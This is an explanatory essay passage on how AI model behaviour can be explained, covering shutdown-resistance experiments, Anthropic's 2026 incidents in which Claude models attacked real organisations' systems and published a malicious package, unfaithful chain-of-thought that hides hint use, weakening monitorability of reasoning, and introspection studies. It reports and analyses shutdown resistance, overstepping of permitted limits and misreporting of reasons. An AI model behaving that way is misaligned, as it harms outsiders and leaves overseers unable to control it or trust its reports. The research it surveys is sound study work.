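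In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined this behaviour using the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that the instructions did not make clear to the model whether finishing the maths or allowing the shutdown was more important. They varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Situation | Complied with the shutdown |
|---|---|
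| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the maths | 100% |

The 7% is an overestimate of resistance, because the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. The last two rows are the most useful for testing self-preservation. If the model wanted to survive for its own sake, it should have resisted most when it faced replacement and kept resisting after it had finished the maths, but it did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions and when the shutdown came after the maths.

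The researchers' explanation of these results still cites a goal, but it replaces survival with one the user supplied, because the model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the maths. A commenter on the study objected that this is exactly what worries people about shutdown resistance, because staying switched on is useful for almost any task. A model may therefore resist shutdown as a means to an end, and a clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing this particular task was enough to explain the results, and that they gave no additional evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

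Both positions fit the table. Researchers could distinguish between them by giving a model a long task, leaving out any instruction about shutdown, and making staying switched on useless for that task. The better-supported explanation of Gemini's resistance in the original experiment is that it was trying to finish the maths and its instructions did not settle whether finishing or allowing shutdown took priority.

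Unclear instructions may not explain every model's behaviour. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that the strength, clarity and position of the instruction all affected how often models resisted shutdown, based on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. But according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording did not eliminate resistance in Palisade's tests, and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 97% of the time, up from 93%. Palisade concluded that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clearer wording in their own set-up, it worked less well than their own wording, so some of the disagreement comes from the exact words used.

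Prompts that stress the importance of a goal could also explain this kind of behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed such language. However, Dawn Song's team told Fortune that it had used no such language in experiments where models acted to keep other models from being shut down. That rules out the language as an explanation of the team's results, but not other alternatives to a survival drive, such as cues in the scenario that suggest a story about loyal machines.

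### Steady goals and incoherent failures

All these tests assume that a model's behaviour is steady enough for a goal to predict it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how often failures have that kind of consistency. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose a language model has to calculate a credit score whose correct value is 50. If it always answers 44, its average squared error is 36, all from bias. If it answers 44 half the time and 52 the other half, its average is 48, so bias contributes 2² = 4 and variance contributes 4² = 16. Variance then makes up 80% of the total error of 20. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence.

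The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. In all these settings, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions account for some of this, since they tend to need more reasoning. But the pattern also appeared when they compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy.

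Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems working on complex tasks are likely to fail inconsistently, in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. This is a good reason to rerun an agent before explaining its mistake by a goal. If the software agent bypassed the restriction in only 3 of 100 runs under identical conditions, "it wanted to finish on time" wouldn't explain why it didn't do so in the other 97.

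But bias and variance do not correspond exactly to having a wrong goal and having none. A model that always gives the same wrong answer may simply lack a fact. And a system with a steady goal can produce varied results, as a burglar does by trying a different house every night. The researchers also chose tasks with clear correct answers, for which they believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing. Where training has rewarded the wrong thing, they expect that bias could come to dominate as models improve. The late version of o3 in the promise experiment may be an example, since it broke its promise in 87% of attempts.

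### Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 incidents

Investigators of a real incident start with one or a few runs, whose circumstances they did not choose. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The exercises were meant to be simulations without internet access, and the instructions described them that way, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The company's first explanation was that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

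In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. In its new assessment, which also covers a fourth incident, Anthropic attributes two tendencies to the models. One is biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. The other is recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

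Much of the evidence comes from resampling. The investigators changed something in the record of an incident and had the model continue from that point many times. This method is close to Woodward's test for causes.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. If it did this because it believed that everything was simulated, signs of a real system should have made it stop. The investigators added such signs when it was about to commit to its plan. It then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

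The original explanation was partly right. The model behaved differently when it was certain the target was real, but not when it only strongly suspected this. "Reckless" seems a fair word for that behavior, as it would be for someone who keeps driving in fog until they see a person in the road.

The investigators also tested whether the model was unable to recognise a real system. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. Inability is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the difference suggests that something about the situation distorted the model's judgment.

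One candidate explanation is momentum, the model's tendency to continue whatever it has been doing. The model stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A strong goal of completing the exercise would not obviously produce such a steep drop, since the goal and the instruction were the same in both cases. Momentum is closer to a habit than to a goal, and Anthropic suspects it also contributed to the biased reasoning.

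The same tests led to a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of reruns from the original record. Adding evidence that the company was real left the rate at about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model's behavior depended on whether it had been given reason to doubt its permission, not on whether it thought the company was real.

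An unreleased research model stopped of its own accord after it recognised a real company's name. When investigators reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original run was a lucky outcome, and on its own it would have misled anyone who took it as evidence that concern for outsiders was part of the model's character. Another test gave better evidence of reluctance. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken exercise without penalty, the model took it in every run soon after its assigned target had become unavailable, which counts against a desire to attack for its own sake.

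Anthropic also considered whether the models had hidden goals, and found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, of cooperation between models or of attempts to avoid oversight. This fits the records, in which the models kept working on the exercises and sometimes tried to give up. This evidence is weaker than the resampling evidence, because failing to find a hidden goal is different from running a test that could have ruled one out. Tools that translate the models' internal activity into text gave some hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic treats these as inconclusive.

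"Recklessness" explains the incidents only if it also applies to other cases. Otherwise it just redescribes what the models did, as "it wanted to do exactly that" would. Anthropic therefore built simulated tasks in ordinary software work and measured how often models tried to get past the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 did so in 59% of runs and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. This suggests that the tendency predicts something beyond the cases that suggested it, although an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 70% on this test without being involved in any of the incidents.

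The resampling also has limits. The edited records still contained the models' earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged more, and other language models did much of the scoring. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and has given the independent evaluator METR access for a separate investigation.

Explaining an output by the model's tendencies does not explain where those tendencies came from. Anthropic found no single cause in training, and biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. However, a version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting boundaries showed less biased reasoning. Anthropic had left some of that training out of the released model, partly because it suspected the training made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

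## Whether a model can explain its own output

Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the 2026 incidents because the explanation had relied on what Claude said about its own beliefs. Such statements are a tempting source because asking a language model for its reasons takes almost no effort and nearly always produces a fluent answer.

The software agent could write about its bypass in several ways. Before acting, it might write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought: "The figures are due at noon, and a token could take days." Afterwards, its user might ask why it bypassed the restriction, and it would write an explanation. An engineer might also ask it to report on an internal state, such as whether it was representing the deadline internally when it acted. A model could be good at one of these and bad at the others.

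### Explanations requested afterwards

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that an explanation requested afterwards is a new output, not a record of how the model produced the earlier one. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts a suitable reply word by word, as it does with any other text. A real explanation of the process would have to draw on facts about it, such as the weights and internal activity involved. If the model has no access to those facts, its reply can reflect them only by luck. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

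Sarkar illustrates the danger with New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar wants chatbots to warn users that they cannot explain their own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against what they wrote, which could still help a user judge the output.

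An explanation can be accurate even though it is a new output, just as a loan officer can accurately explain yesterday's refusal. The argument therefore depends on whether the model has access to the earlier process, and Sarkar's premise about this is only partly true. Attention lets a language model use the numbers it computed at earlier words as well as the words themselves, so some information about what led to the bypass may still be available when the model explains it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses that information. The premise is more convincing for training, since nothing in the conversation records which examples taught the model to treat deadlines as urgent.

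Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer can help to produce that answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. Suppose a model works out our applicant's credit score and writes "50 + 20 = 70, 70 − 18 = 52, 52 − 16 = 36". Each new number depends partly on the text before it, so if an engineer changed the 18 to 8 and let the model continue, it would probably arrive at 46. Sarkar thinks it makes no difference if the user requests the answer and the explanation in a single prompt, but that is right only when the explanation comes after the answer.

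Still, the model might have reached the same answer without the steps, or something it never wrote down might have influenced it.

### Whether written reasoning affects the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes similar experiments in which models often reached the right answer despite errors in the reasoning.

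Researchers can test whether a model's explanation leaves out an influence by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In one 2023 experiment, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option for new questions too, but their reasoning did not mention its position.

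Models trained to reason at length before answering often fail to mention what changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

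Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint and then with each type of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option. This happened in 10,276 cases with text hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

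| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the scores differ because the new hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient, and that the model may also have changed in the meantime.

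The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. A second classifier, which counted certain key phrases as acknowledgement, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%. Models apparently almost always mentioned the professor but often did not say that the professor's opinion decided their answer. That difference matters to an applicant who wants to know why a model refused her. If her postcode decided the outcome, an explanation that mentioned it in passing but attributed the refusal to her late payments would still mislead her.

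A customer who sees only a model's final answer will also learn less than an engineer who can read its reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. However, the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so many of the final answers may have been too short to include it.

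Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument is probably not what led to the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but still sometimes failed it.

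Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that written reasoning can still help people monitor a model even if it does not exactly match the computation. An engineer who reads "I'll get around the restriction" in an agent's reasoning can stop the agent without knowing whether the sentence gives all of its reasons.

But written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, partly because they can solve more problems without writing anything out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also finds that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. This also makes written reasoning less reliable as an explanation. If a model can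 solve a problem only by writing out the steps, the steps must have contributed to its answer, but a model that doesn't need them may write steps that had no effect on its answer.

### Reports on internal states

To test whether a model can report on its own internal activity, researchers need to know what that activity is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026, first released in 2025) solves this by putting a known concept into the model. For the concept "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activity when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted its average activity when asked about other words. Adding the result to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation makes the model represent bread even though nobody has mentioned it.

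Lindsey told the models that researchers might inject thoughts into them and asked whether they noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and in 100 trials without an injection it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

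In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually replied that it was an accident. It was more likely to reply that it had meant to say it if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence, but not if Lindsey injected the concept after the answer. So Claude's reply depended on its activity before the answer, which Sarkar's argument assumes a model cannot access. But Claude also made up a story about why bread had come to mind, so although it had some access to what it was about to say, it apparently had no access to the reason.

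Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the first experiment shows a model monitoring its own states. A model could report injections at the right times just by detecting that something was unusual. To test this, they added trials in which they left the model's activity unchanged but used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Because only Anthropic can change Claude's activity, they used two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern. These models often classified the prompts as injections. Even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, they could not reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

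Detecting that something is unusual does not explain how Claude named the right concept. It may have done so simply because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without identifying its content. In contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could report where in a text researchers had changed the models' activity, and found signs that they process information about their own states before reporting it.

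Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that someone who saw only the input could not match, and the model must represent those states as its own. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number was too large, without monitoring itself in any richer sense. The second condition may matter for debates about AI minds, but an engineer investigating the bypass could make do with such a program if its reports were accurate, so the first condition is the important one for explaining outputs.

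A model's correct report about itself doesn't always come from access to its own internal states. In one study, a model correctly reported its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later work showed that such reports follow the style of the text the model has written rather than the setting itself, so any reader of the text could have made the same guess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

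The most encouraging result for explanation comes from a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss. The study trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different factors, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from common sense. They may still have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they made them, but that difference would matter little to an applicant who wanted to know how much her late payments counted.

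### People who misreport their reasons

People also give false reasons for their choices without realising it. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known experiment, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, passers-by judged the quality of several items of clothing and strongly favoured whichever was furthest to the right. Nobody mentioned the item's position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested likewise followed the position of an answer without mentioning it.

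Later work is more favorable to human introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, as rental homes do, and then described how they chose. The researchers inferred the actual process from the pattern of choices. Participants' accuracy varied a lot, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the clothing experiment does not show introspection to be untrustworthy, because the usual interpretations of the experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

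These findings are compatible. People may know which features of a home they weighed and still not notice that an item's position swayed them. Similarly, models reported the weights they had learned but often failed to mention hints. In both cases, we should be more careful with an explanation when the real cause might be something the speaker would not regard as a reason.

Human mistakes are a reason to trust people's explanations less, and they don't make a model's explanations more trustworthy. We often accept a loan officer's explanation because she will probably stick to it and because we have no alternative. We can't return her to the moment before her decision and show her the same application without the late payments. A bank can run that test on a model, so it has less excuse for accepting the model's explanation without testing it.

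### Removing the cited factor

A faithful explanation cites what produced the output. But we can rely on a model's self-explanations in new cases only if they also depend on that cause, meaning that the model would have cited a different cause if a different one had produced the output. Lindsey calls this dependence "grounding". *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for grounding inside the model, by checking whether the computation that makes the decision and the one that reports on it have the same structure.

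A simpler test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to remove the factor the explanation cites, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Suppose a language model refuses our applicant in 96 of 100 runs and gives her late payments as the reason. If it refuses her in only 10 of 100 runs after the bank deletes them, the explanation has passed. If it still refuses her in 94, the late payments made almost no difference. When an explanation cites two factors that would each have been enough for a refusal, the bank has to remove both. It should also change factors the explanation leaves out, such as her postcode, because a model can cite a real influence and omit a bigger one.

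Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea on a large scale. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will resign, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. They then found a similar case in the data, for instance a patient who differed only in age. Other models predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once without seeing its explanation and once after reading it. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

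Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with actual gains ranging from 11% to about 37%. They helped most with diabetes cases (43% on average) and least with moral dilemmas (6%). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test that includes human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

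Much of this benefit did not require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They attribute this difference to privileged access. But Song and colleagues had objected to earlier studies of this kind, arguing that a model may predict itself well just because other models are less similar to it. The objection seems to apply here too, because the replacement explanations all came from other model families.

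An explanation that improves predictions may still be unfaithful, because the factor it cites may only correlate with the real cause, as late payments did with postcodes. The tasks also gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, unlike the training in which models exploited hints and hardly ever mentioned them.

About 15% of explanations from the weakest models, and 6 to 9% of those from leading ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

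Some of the failures are due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently another time, but Mayne and colleagues estimate that most are not. An applicant who receives a single explanation cannot tell from reading it whether it is misleading.
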